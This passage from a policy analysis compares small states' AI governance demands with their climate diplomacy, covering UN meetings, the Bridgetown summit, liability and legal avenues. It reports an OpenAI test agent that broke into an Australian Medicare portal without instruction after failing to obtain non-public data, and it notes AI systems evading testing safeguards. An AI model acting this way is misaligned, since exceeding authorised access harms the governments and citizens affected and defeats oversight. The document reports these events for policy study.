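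Governments have been forming other groups of this kind. Tanner and colleagues count 34 countries that signed a joint statement on AI with the United States in June 2026, and 29 that signed an agreement in July to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. The United States and China also have a narrow agreement with each other on AI incidents. A few small or poor states have direct access to the companies. The leaders of Singapore and Togo sit with executives from Nvidia, Google and Anthropic on a commission of about 44 people organised through ITU, but its stated priority is to connect people who are still offline.

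Small groups of governments have also tried to settle the climate talks, but those that wrote the Copenhagen Accord wanted the full COP to adopt it, so Tuvalu and others could refuse. The signatories of the White House accord and the Paris Call have not asked the General Assembly or the Dialogue to adopt either text, so small states have had no similar chance to hold out for changes.

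## What small states have asked for on AI, from Geneva to Bridgetown

The islands' 1.5°C demand was a single number that governments with very different economies could all support, and anyone could check whether a draft text included it. Small and poor states have not settled on an equivalent for AI. Some of their requests are for access to the chips, data, skills and money that a country needs to use and govern AI. Others are for restraint, meaning tests, limits and liability that would bind the companies building the most capable models. Access dominated the UN's meeting in Geneva in July 2026, and restraint got more attention at a summit in Barbados in November.

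### Speeches in Geneva

On the second day of the Global Dialogue, a minister spoke for the Maldives, which has about half a million people on some 1,000 islands. The machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* gives his three priorities: investment in data systems and institutions as well as in applications, a long-term commitment to training, and systems that work together, so that a small government can add new tools gradually. He asked the countries at the frontier to build the technology "as a bridge, not as a wall". He wanted small governments to be able to use AI safely but did not ask developers to test or limit anything.

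Several LDCs made similar requests. Chad's minister complained that very few people control the development of AI and called for "differentiated" cooperation to help countries with modest infrastructure. The word recalls a principle of the climate treaty, under which all countries share responsibility but richer ones do more. Paula Ingabire of Rwanda listed infrastructure, skills and finance as the priorities. She also thought that Africa should look within the continent for solutions, and pointed out that 49 African countries had adopted a joint declaration on AI in Kigali the year before. Senegal spoke for an international network on AI training and expertise, and asked governments, companies and foundations to support it with money and staff.

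Indonesia, which is neither an LDC nor a member of AOSIS, summed up its position as "capacity before compliance". That sequence is reasonable for a government that lacks the staff to enforce rules, but any government can also cite it as a reason to delay them.

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, later said that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). This gap helps explain why access comes first. A government without such a team could do little with a developer's warning about a dangerous model, so some requests for access are also requests for safety.

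A UNESCO official told the Geneva meeting that UN bodies already had 623 initiatives to build AI capacity, but that only 87 involved more than one body. Most of the output was software tools and research, with much less training. A ministry with two or three people working on AI may get more from one well-funded programme than from a choice of several hundred.

### The Group of 77 and China

Uruguay spoke in Geneva for the G77 and China, to which most islands and LDCs belong. Its statement (Group of 77, 2026) calls AI "first and foremost, a development issue". It proposes making capacity-building a permanent part of international cooperation, finding voluntary funding for it, using the Dialogue to match countries with practical help, and coordinating the UN's own work better. The group wanted to judge the Dialogue by whether more developing countries get knowledge, infrastructure, finance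 and technology. It supported transparency and human oversight as principles, but said countries would need "concrete support" to apply them.

The group had been firmer about restraint two months earlier. At a preparatory meeting in New York on 8 May, Uruguay said on its behalf that "voluntary approaches alone are insufficient to address systemic risks", in a second statement from the Group of 77 (2026). This was the closest the group came to asking for binding rules on developers, but it left the sentence out of its July statement to ministers from around the world. The two meetings had different agendas, so the omission may not mean that the group changed its mind.

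In May the group also objected to measures that restrict the flow of technology. China has the most to gain from this objection, because the United States limits exports of advanced chips to it. An island that wants enough chips for a university has much less at stake. In the climate talks, the G77's common position left out what the islands most needed, so they had to press for the 1.5°C limit separately. The group's AI statements do cover what many small states say they want, so these states have had less reason to break away.

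In Geneva, the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, made seven requests in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). The first six are for finance, training partnerships, compulsory sharing of technology, open-source AI, compatible but not identical rules, and control over national data. The seventh is for developing countries to help set technical standards, approaches to safety and methods of evaluation. This would give them a role in deciding on restraint, but the request does not specify what the restraint should be.

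### Who asked for restraint

Some governments in Geneva discussed managing AI risks. Singapore's minister, Josephine Teo, described her country's work with international standards bodies on a common method for testing generative AI. Singapore had also brought together safety researchers, who agreed on a list of research priorities. Bahrain, an island state outside AOSIS, was leading exploratory work on a possible global treaty on AI risks. Pakistan's minister said that inclusion must mean "a voice in writing the rules" and that inclusion without investment was an empty promise.

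| Speaker in Geneva | Access | Restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Maldives | Data systems, institutions, long-term training | Tools that small governments can use safely |
| Chad | More help for countries with modest infrastructure | Ethical principles |
| Rwanda | Infrastructure, skills and finance | Compatible rules across Africa |
| Senegal, for the training network | A global fund, expertise, data and compute | None |
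| Singapore | Infrastructure, data and skills | A common method for testing AI |
| Bahrain | Training and trusted adoption | Preliminary work on a treaty |
| G77 and China | Finance, technology and training | Transparency and human oversight, with help to apply them |

None of these speakers named a test that a developer would have to pass before releasing a model, or said who should pay for damage a model caused. The speeches are not a representative sample, but they fit the priority governments gave to capacity-building in the UN's consultations.

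Earlier cooperation among small states also focused on using AI well. In September 2024, Singapore and Rwanda launched an AI Playbook for Small States through the Forum of Small States, an informal group of more than 100 UN members. The playbook collects members' experience with national AI strategies and policies, so it is mainly advice from small governments to one another. AOSIS would be the obvious body to turn such experience into a joint demand, but its mandate is climate, oceans and sustainable development. The Maldives and Singapore, both AOSIS members, spoke in Geneva on their own behalf.

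The interests of Singapore and the Maldives also differ more on AI than on climate. Rising seas threaten both countries, but Singapore sells advanced technology and advises other governments on how to manage it, while the Maldives mostly wants public services to work as well on remote islands as in the capital.

### The Finnish and Norwegian call

The most detailed request for restraint came from northern Europe. On 21 September 2026 Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, published a short appeal that other leaders could sign. President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) refers to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and broken into real computer systems. The signatories asked three groups to act:

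- Companies should adopt open safety procedures, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when a model crosses a threshold of capability.

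This goes further than either of the G77's statements, but the call does not define the thresholds or specify what states should do once they meet. "Mandatory" is also an odd word in a request to companies, because only a government can make every company test its models. UN members would only "explore" the new institution, much as governments in Copenhagen promised only to consider 1.5°C.

At the launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries had signed, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 21 countries and the European Commission, but the list has 20 countries because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, but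 not the United States, China, the UK or France.

Singapore was the only AOSIS member at the launch, and no LDC signed then. By 20 November, 32 states and the Commission had signed. A small state had good reason to join, since the call's second request would give it access to evaluation that it could not afford by itself. That request is probably the closest the call comes to what the islands and LDCs asked for in Geneva.

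### The summit in Bridgetown

Barbados and the UN held the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. Gill said that 135 leaders had raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's main week of speeches that September, up from three in 2017. The summit left out military uses of AI, and one of its two roundtables covered access, inclusion and languages. The organisers planned no negotiated text.

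They expected about 150 participants, some of them online, including ministers from Finland and Norway, company executives, the heads of AI safety institutes and members of the UN's Scientific Panel. The United States was to send a senior diplomat, and some Chinese experts were also due to attend. 谭 (2026) reports in *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*, a Chinese-language article for the news agency Xinhua, that more than 250 people eventually took part. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, spoke only by video. The turnout was good for a one-day meeting on an island of fewer than 300,000 people, though the diplomat and the experts could hear requests there more easily than they could agree to them.

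The summit produced the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Although its title refers to safety, its best-reported request is for access to AI. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) summarises it as an appeal to governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. That summary is only one sentence and may leave out a good deal, but 谭's report describes the Call in almost the same way.

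Participants also proposed regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing for AI. Governments, businesses and charities would jointly provide each country with a basic level of computing power. The idea suits small states because a single island might leave its own chips idle for much of the year and struggle to hire people to maintain them. A pool could let a university in Barbados adapt an open model or test how a commercial one behaves. It would not make the Caribbean a developer of frontier models, which need far larger clusters. Participants did not put a figure on the basic level, so nobody could yet say whether donors had met it.

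Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded the Finnish and Norwegian call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. Ranne's government had sponsored the call and had an interest in saying so. But Mottley also reported that participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, which matches the call's title and aim. The summit does not seem to have turned the call's requests into commitments, and it had no obvious way to do so without a negotiated outcome.

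### Mottley's requests

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, argued that safety and inclusion are inseparable because a country that cannot understand or regulate AI systems cannot protect its people. She wanted every country to be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Sebastian Bastian of the Bahamas had warned in September that access would mean little without the capacity to use and maintain the technology, The Tribune reported.

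Among small states' requests, testing best combines access with restraint. The day before the summit, the UN's Scientific Panel published a short brief on AI capacity, which found, according to allAfrica, that models perform much worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles. A developer in California may not notice that a model gives dangerous medical advice in a creole, but local testers could. They would need computing power and training to do this well, and could then ask the developer to fix the specific problems they found.

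Mottley went further in a public conversation with Guterres. When asked, she agreed that a frontier AI company should pay for the damage if its agent broke into a Barbadian bank. She also agreed that her government needed a "kill switch" to end the country's use of a company's models at once if something went badly wrong. She said the power to stop using a product "has to be a condition of the sale".

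A kill switch could help if a model that ran part of the Barbadian government malfunctioned. It would probably not stop an agent that attacked a bank from a server abroad, because Barbados would not be the customer. Developer liability could cover that attack, but a claimant would have to trace the agent to a model and show why the developer should pay for what a user or the agent did. Barbados would also need a court whose judgment the company would obey. The islands faced similar difficulties over climate damage, although connecting one AI company to one hacked bank would be easier than connecting a country's emissions to a particular flood.

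The requests were also informal. Mottley agreed in conversation with two scenarios that someone else supplied, whereas Vanuatu's 1991 insurance proposal was a written text with a formula for sharing the cost. Nothing in the accounts of the Bridgetown Call to Action suggests that it includes liability or a kill switch. Still, Mottley's answers were more demanding than the speeches in Geneva, because she was prepared to make a frontier company bear a cost.

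### Guterres's framework

Guterres used the summit to ask governments to begin talks on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that he wanted it to include countries around the world and to be ready within a year. It would cover:

- shared safety measures and common approaches to testing
- clear safeguards and standards
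- basic requirements for transparency
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- help for every country to put these into practice

The list combines access and restraint, and most states could support some of it. Guterres added that no single model would suit every country, but that comparable tests and agreed terms would let governments learn from one another's serious incidents. A small state could then rely on a test done elsewhere by a tester it trusted.

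It is less clear how much the framework would require of developers. Gill described it as something countries could use to build their own safety systems, not as a treaty or regulation. Independent oversight of advanced models is a much bigger aim. If the framework is only guidance, an overseer would depend on companies to give it access, but the United States will probably oppose anything stronger, as it opposed the appointment of the Scientific Panel.

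The day after the summit, Guterres told the Security Council that governments should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and that "accountability must also reach the companies". Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he also compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which people came to trust because governments held their makers to account. He had already told AI rivals in September that the world "cannot afford a race to the bottom on AI safety", according to Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026).

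Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push the proposal. Guterres's deadline falls in November 2027, six months after the Dialogue's second meeting and early in the Assembly session that will review the UN's digital agreement. Both are natural places for governments to take up the proposal, but they are not required to do so.

### How the capability holders responded

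In Geneva, the United States representative had argued that companies understand where AI is going and governments do not, and that only voluntary cooperation between them is "agile enough" for AI security. She also said that the Trump administration wanted to spread "the full AI stack", meaning everything from chips to applications, across partner countries. The United States therefore rejected binding restraint but offered access on terms it would work out with each partner.

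China's position is harder to separate from that of the developing countries, because China joins the G77's statements and belongs to the training network that Senegal spoke for. Access also suits China's interests, because Chinese companies publish many of the most capable open models, and developing countries that adopt them become users of Chinese technology.

Microsoft's Smith told the summit that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but also that it needed to spread faster, especially in the Global South. Microsoft sells cloud computing, so it would benefit from that spread. Smith may still be right, but a company has less to lose by supporting access than by supporting liability. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral had come close to meeting one of Mottley's requests by promising shutdown mechanisms when they signed the Paris Call, according to Stanciuc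 (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. Mottley wanted the buyer to control the switch, and a mechanism that only the developer can use would not give Barbados that control. The French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power.

The governments behind the Paris Call also spoke of making advanced AI "widely available to all" (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). Macron told the summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, up from six countries and ten companies two weeks earlier. He argued that companies should have to accept the call's principles to get access to markets. That would make a voluntary promise much more like a rule, but neither the United States nor China had agreed to any such requirement.

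Small states may find it easier to win some form of access to AI than restraint on it, because companies gain customers and governments gain partners when poor countries adopt AI. But providing free computing power and training costs money, and the UN's proposed Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building would depend on voluntary contributions, as the loss and damage fund does. Small states would be asking for help from the companies and governments they wanted to restrain.

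### Compared with the islands' early steps on climate

Bridgetown is more like the 1989 meeting in Malé, where a few small states called for talks on a climate treaty, than the campaign for 1.5°C. The islands had no agreed numerical target in 1989 either.

| | The islands on climate | Small states on AI after Bridgetown |
|---|---|---|
| A measurable demand | None in 1989; a 20 percent cut in emissions by 2005 in the 1994 draft; 1.5°C from 2008 | None; the framework has a deadline, but the chip pools and testing have no targets |
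| A body obliged to answer | None in 1989; the COP from 1995 | None |
| Rich allies | Few at first; the EU and the United States in the 2015 coalition | European states, Canada and Australia, but neither the United States nor China |
| Author of the main demand for restraint | The islands | Finland and Norway |

When the islands met in Malé in November 1989, there was no body to answer their requests, but 13 months later the General Assembly opened negotiations on a climate treaty. The islands were not the main cause, since scientists and several rich governments also wanted a treaty, but they got a forum in which to press their claims. Guterres has asked for something similar on AI. The United States took part in the climate negotiations and ratified the resulting treaty, but its government now rejects global governance for AI.

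Small states have found rich allies on AI much sooner than they did on 1.5°C. European governments had written a call for testing and verification before the Bridgetown summit met. On climate, the islands spent years looking for rich countries to support them, but they chose their own demands. The Finnish and Norwegian call does not mention liability, a buyer's right to switch a model off, or testing in local languages. If small states only add their signatures, they will strengthen a reasonable proposal that leaves out most of what Mottley wanted.

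A joint demand could include both access and restraint, just as the islands asked for both money and a temperature limit in the climate talks. But those climate demands became specific enough for other governments to accept or refuse, while "more capacity" is so general that almost anyone can agree to it. After Malé, the islands took 19 years to arrive at their 1.5°C demand. Guterres has given governments one year to develop his framework, and their next scheduled chance to negotiate common wording on AI is the meeting in New York in May 2027.

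## What states without compute can prove, withhold or offer

The islands' case on climate rested on harm that other governments could verify. Tide gauges and satellites measure the rising sea, and maps show which countries have no high ground. A government without compute that wants rules for frontier AI has more trouble showing that it is especially vulnerable. It also has to work out what those with frontier AI would lose if it refused to cooperate, and what anyone would gain if it helped.

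### Which states are most exposed

AI can do harm almost anywhere. Scammers can use a cloned voice to cheat pensioners in London as easily as in Apia, and there is more money to steal in London. Rich countries also have more of the office jobs that AI can do. In 2025 the International Labour Organization estimated that 34 percent of workers in high-income countries had jobs with some exposure to generative AI, against 11 percent in low-income ones. These figures reflect tasks that AI might change and don't predict job losses, but they give poor countries little support for claiming to be the main victims.

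States without compute have a better case when they argue that they are poorly equipped to cope with cyber threats. In November 2022, before AI agents were much use to hackers, an attack took down the Vanuatu government's networks for about a month, and officials went back to pen and paper. In October 2026, Australia had to take several government websites offline and patch them after researchers used AI to find flaws in a common programming language, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A government without a security team might not have heard about the flaws in time.

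| Exposure | States it affects most | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cyber defence | Low-income states | Six incident response teams, against 500 in high-income states |
| Outsourced service jobs | The Philippines and India, and on a smaller scale Jamaica and Fiji | Mostly forecasts |
| Small languages | Papua New Guinea, with more than 800 languages, and creole-speaking islands | Models perform worse in many languages and can be less safe |
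| Dependence on foreign systems | Almost everyone except the United States and China | Those two countries have about 90 percent of leading computing power |

Each kind of exposure affects a different set of countries. The Philippines has far more call-centre workers than all the small island states combined, but it belongs to neither AOSIS nor the LDCs. Singapore relies on foreign models but has excellent cyber defences. No group is as distinctly exposed to AI as the atolls are to sea-level rise. Dependence is the most widely shared exposure, and it will probably grow. *Two nodes of interaction* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) notes in a discussion of sovereignty that AI is beginning to underpin key sectors and services.

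A claim can rely on forecasts and still be credible. When Vanuatu proposed its insurance pool in 1991, most of the losses it was meant to cover were decades away, but few people doubted that seas would rise as they warmed. Economists still disagree about whether AI will leave Jamaica's call centres with fewer jobs or just different ones.

### The Medicare portal breach

The clearest case of a frontier model causing harm across borders happened in Australia, a rich country. In June 2026 OpenAI ran an internal test in which an AI agent, without the usual safeguards of public models, had to find figures on Australia's medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, the agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* calls this perhaps the first time a frontier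 model has hacked a state's systems without anyone telling it to.

The government later tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct what happened, with times given in Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
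| 12 August | By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after reviewing "billions" of agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible, keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the vulnerability exists |
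| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security bodies learn of the breach |

According to Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, the breach went undiscovered for 54 days, and another 30 days passed before OpenAI told the government. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach in New York on 23 September, the day the Security Council was discussing frontier AI.

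This harm was much easier to trace than climate damage, because an OpenAI agent entered one server on a known date and the company admitted it. But Australia could trace the breach only because OpenAI reported it, as Australia's own defences had failed to detect it for nearly three months. Unlike an atoll, which can measure the sea at its own harbour, a hacked government may depend on logs that only the developer holds.

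A duty to notify would have helped a little. If OpenAI had been required to report the breach within 72 hours of discovering it, Services Australia would have heard by mid-August, almost four weeks earlier than it did. The duty would not have helped during the first 54 days. A small state would also need somebody to read the notification email, and Australia took a day and a half to do that.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Albanese called the direct implications "minor". As evidence for a compensation claim, the case is roughly the reverse of a climate case, because the cause is clear but the loss is small.

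Australia nevertheless reacted strongly, announcing a dedicated AI safety regulator on 10 November. The regulator could fine companies that break safety obligations, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report security incidents "rapidly". The government also accepted 18 recommendations from an internal review. One is to consider a criminal offence of "failure to prevent", which would apply when a company's model does harm and the company took no reasonable steps to stop it. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone at the company intended the harm. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, Albanese did not answer directly. The legal gap extends beyond Australia. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) finds essential gaps in legal liability for AI agents, especially for the companies that develop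 the models.

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI admits that its models accessed government websites without authorisation and says that it should have handled its response better. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, then apologised to members of parliament in person. Kiribati might not have got the same treatment, because Australia has a large market, a close alliance with the United States and land for data centres. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that the breach brought closer scrutiny of data-centre approvals, which AI companies care about.

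### What they could withhold

Pacific islands have shown with tuna that limiting access to a resource can be profitable. Eight of them, whose waters supply about half the world's skipjack, agreed to cap the number of fishing days and set a minimum price for each day. Their income from foreign fleets rose from about $60 million in 2010 to around $500 million a year within a decade. The fleets paid because they could not easily find as many fish elsewhere.

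The 74 small islands and LDCs in the UN have few equivalents in AI.

| Asset | Who among the 74 holds it | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to customers | Bangladesh and other populous LDCs | Together the 74 produce only about 2 percent of world output |
| Data | Governments with health records or archives in small languages | Developers can do without it, and models then stay poor in those languages |
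| Minerals | The Democratic Republic of the Congo, Rwanda and Guinea | Governments want money or security for them |
| Energy and data-centre sites | Singapore, Ethiopia and Laos | Companies can build elsewhere |
| UN votes | All of them | The Assembly only makes recommendations, and the group rarely votes together |
| Joining a treaty | All of them | No global treaty is on offer, and the United States does not want one |

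The Democratic Republic of the Congo, an LDC, has the strongest bargaining position. It mines about three-quarters of the world's cobalt and, with Rwanda, more than half of its tantalum, a metal used in small components on server circuit boards. In February 2025 it suspended cobalt exports, and later replaced the ban with quotas. The price more than doubled within the year. But Congo was trying to raise the price of a metal that mostly goes into batteries, and it asked for nothing on AI. It also has a war in its east, and in December 2025 it signed a partnership with the United States that covers minerals. A government in that position would give up a great deal if it used its bargaining power on model testing.

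Data centre sites are easier to replace than minerals. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they used so much land and electricity. Developers built many across the strait in Johor, Malaysia, instead, and Singapore resumed approvals in 2022. Ethiopia and Laos have cheap hydropower, but so do several richer countries with better network links.

The 74 states are a slightly more attractive market by population than by income. They have about 15 percent of the world's people, and companies that want another billion users will eventually have to look there. For now, the companies have other priorities. According to the Washington think tank Brookings, capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle should exceed $700 billion in 2026, close to a third of what the 74 states produce in a year. Companies investing on that scale might add a language or a reporting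 address to please a small customer, but they are unlikely to delay a model for one.

Small states can offer their votes and diplomatic recognition to governments that compete for them. Several AOSIS members are among the dozen or so states that recognise Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made, and China and Taiwan have courted such governments for decades. But each state controls its own vote and recognition, and usually trades them for aid. The May 2026 vote to endorse the climate opinion shows how hard it is to get states to vote as a bloc. allAfrica (2026) reports that Liberia and Yemen, both LDCs, were among the eight countries that voted against it, along with the United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia.

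### What refusal would cost

A government without its own models has two bad options. If it adopts American or Chinese systems, the supplier may later raise the price, cut off the service, keep the best capabilities for itself or misuse the data. If it refuses them, its firms and ministries fall behind. The poorest states have the strongest complaint about dependence but are the least able to pay for a substitute.

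Open models make it somewhat easier for a state to refuse a company's terms without giving up AI altogether. Once a ministry in Dakar has downloaded one, nobody in California or Hangzhou can switch it off. But the ministry still needs chips to run the model, and governments have shown they will restrict chips to apply pressure. Brookings notes that in 2025 the United States required a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then later reversed the decision. Washington could restrict sales to Senegal much more easily.

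A capability holder can also retaliate by means other than technology. The Marshall Islands, Palau and Micronesia receive American funding under agreements worth about $7 billion over 20 years. Despite this funding, the Marshall Islands has opposed large emitters in the climate talks, but its vote at a COP did not interrupt any service its hospitals used.

### What they could offer

The most obvious thing states without compute can offer is legitimacy. A rule that small island states and the least developed countries support looks less like an arrangement among rich countries. This matters to Guterres and European governments, but much less to the Trump administration.

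Small states' cooperation can matter to a company with a damaged reputation. In its apology, OpenAI promises to work with Australia on how developers and governments should identify, disclose and respond to incidents like the one it apologized for. Small states could jointly offer to try the same procedure. They might set up a shared regional office to receive warnings at any hour, and in return the company would have to send them by a set deadline. This would be a very small burden on a developer, and a government could easily check whether a warning arrived on time.

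Small states can also offer to host, as Barbados showed in November, and they can start initiatives that large states would not. In 1989 Trinidad and Tobago asked the General Assembly to revive the idea of an international criminal court, mainly because it wanted help against drug traffickers. The court opened in 2002, but the United States, China and Russia have never joined. The precedent is therefore better evidence that small states can help create an institution than that they can bind the states that most need to be in it.

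### Partnership with middle powers

Middle powers are states such as Canada, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which have strong economies but none of the leading frontier developers. Some of them make products that American AI companies need. The Netherlands builds the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korea makes most of the fast memory used with those chips.

Forethought, a research group, proposes a deal in which middle powers keep supplying the United States with chips in return for access to frontier AI. To bargain for this, they need a believable alternative, which in the end means threatening to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead. Later, when the stakes are clearer, they might also demand kill switches on American data centres, in case the United States broke the deal once it no longer needed its suppliers. Forethought concedes that the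 threat to supply China is far outside what governments would now consider.

The islands and LDCs make none of these goods, so they could not carry out the threat, and a deal of this kind might leave them out. Under other proposals, middle powers would pool money, talent and computing power to develop strong models of their own. Brookings objects that no coalition of them could match American spending dollar for dollar. It puts private AI investment in the United States at nearly $286 billion in 2025, more than 23 times the reported Chinese figure, although the Chinese figure leaves out much state funding. Brookings concludes only that scattered national projects will not change the balance, which is as much an argument for pooling as against it.

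Researchers who want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, have proposed a more drastic plan. Middle powers would sign a binding treaty without waiting for the United States or China. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. If an outsider continued dangerous research, members would tighten export controls, then impose sanctions, and finally isolate it economically. In extreme cases, they could claim a right of self-defence. Each new member would make it harder for others to stay out. The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its people.

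Under that formula, small and poor states would have something that richer ones need. The shares below are approximate.

| Members | Share of world output | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| The 74 islands and LDCs | 2% | 15% |
| The EU and Canada | 20% | 6% |
| All of them together | 22% | 21% |

This treaty would give Bangladesh and Ethiopia more weight than most of Europe on one of its two tests, whereas a treaty with a compute threshold would give the 74 none. They could reasonably ask for something in return. The import restrictions would cut them off from American AI services, so richer members would have to supply computing power and models to replace those services. The 74 would then be signing up to restraint in exchange for the access they asked for in Geneva.

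Critics doubt that the plan would withstand American pressure. If American leaders thought superintelligence was two to five years away, they might accept enormous economic losses to get there first. They could also press members one at a time, and the poorest would be the easiest to pressure into leaving. Supporters answer that the treaty could punish defectors heavily, but admit that it would need governments deeply convinced of the danger. Few small states have expressed that conviction, and most could not realistically defend themselves against the United States.

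Under one plan led by the two superpowers, the United States and China would cap the size of training runs and track AI chips to check compliance. Its supporters argue that states controlling chips, factories and cloud services could enforce the cap even if many countries stayed out. If they are right, a small state's signature is hardly needed. The signature would matter more if chips leaked onto the black market, because any country with a power station could then hide a data centre. A government could hint at becoming a haven for hidden data centres, but that would damage the moral standing on which the rest of its case depends.

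### An advisory opinion on AI

Vanuatu obtained the climate opinion without any of these assets, by winning a majority in the General Assembly. Article 96 of the UN Charter lets the Assembly ask the International Court of Justice about any legal question, but no government appears to have proposed asking one about AI.

The votes may take time to assemble. Courthouse News reports that Bangladesh, the Marshall Islands and Palau each tried to get a climate opinion and failed. Vanuatu succeeded in 2023 with a core group of 17 other countries, according to UN News' *General Assembly votes to seek World Court’s opinion* (2023). The Court then took almost 28 months to respond. At that pace, a request on AI adopted in late 2027 would get an answer around the beginning of 2030, when the technology could be radically different.

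The judges would also have less law to work with, because the treaties and COP decisions behind much of the climate opinion have no equivalent on AI. Foster (2025) summarises that opinion as requiring states to act with due diligence and do their utmost to limit climate change. Due diligence means taking reasonable care to prevent harm, so a state can meet the duty even if harm occurs. For AI, the judges would most likely rely on the part of this reasoning that comes from customary law, that a state must not knowingly let people use its territory to injure other states.

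How much the duty requires is uncertain. *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Cyber Operations* (2026), which law professor Eric Talbot Jensen wrote for the Lieber Institute's military audience, separates the strict version the Court applied to the climate from a weaker one for cyberspace. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a leading guide to the law on cyber operations, concludes that a state must act only if it knows about the operation and the harm is serious. It finds no duty to prevent such operations or even to monitor for them.

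The Medicare breach shows how much depends on which version of the duty applies. Under the weak version, the United States did nothing wrong in June, because OpenAI itself did not yet know what its agent had done, and the harm was probably too small anyway. Under the strict version, a court would ask whether the United States had proper rules for companies that test such agents, and whether it enforced them. The climate judges made three findings that would suit a small state very well. They found the duty particularly relevant where private companies carry out the activity, as they do in AI. They also held that a state may not ignore "plausible indications of potential risks" and that more capable states must do more.

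Jensen thinks extending the Court's reasoning to computer networks would be a mistake, because it would force governments to watch private networks closely and might expose states with little technical capacity to legal claims. The second worry is weaker than the first, since the Court expects less of poor states. Jensen is right that the Court confined its reasoning to the environment. It said that every state has a legal interest in protecting the atmosphere and the high seas, and it would have to go further to say the same about computer networks.

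Human rights law offers another basis. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the right to life already obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse inaction when the harm may be irreversible. The UN Human Rights Committee requires states to deal with "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, even if they never materialise. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has held that a state can be responsible for damage abroad from activities on its territory. Druzin and colleagues derive from this a duty to license and supervise dangerous AI work, whoever does it. The duty would fall on governments, since human rights law does not yet bind companies directly.

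Their argument has weak points. The strongest statements about precaution that they cite concern the environment, so applying those statements to AI raises much the same problem as applying due diligence does. They also cite a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders against Australia, in which the Human Rights Committee considered threats from sea level rise 10 to 15 years ahead. The Committee found that Australia had violated the islanders' rights to family life and culture, but most of its members found no violation of the right to life. The United States has also long denied that its main human rights treaty obligations extend to people outside its territory.

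If the Court answered a request by endorsing the weak version of due diligence for cyberspace, developers' home governments could cite the ruling against stricter rules. Small states could lower this risk by asking a narrow question, such as what a government must do when it learns that a company on its territory has breached another state's systems. Even the weak version requires some response once a government knows. An answer might support a duty to pass on warnings, but it would not address how models are trained.

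### The islands had nothing material to withhold either

AOSIS got a review of the 2°C limit, a reference to 1.5°C and eventually a fund, although anyone who had drawn up a similar inventory for it in 1990 would have expected it to fail. Its members had no fuel that large emitters needed, their markets were tiny, and they relied on aid from several of the governments they were criticising. A lack of minerals or chips is therefore a poor reason to predict that small states will get nothing on AI.

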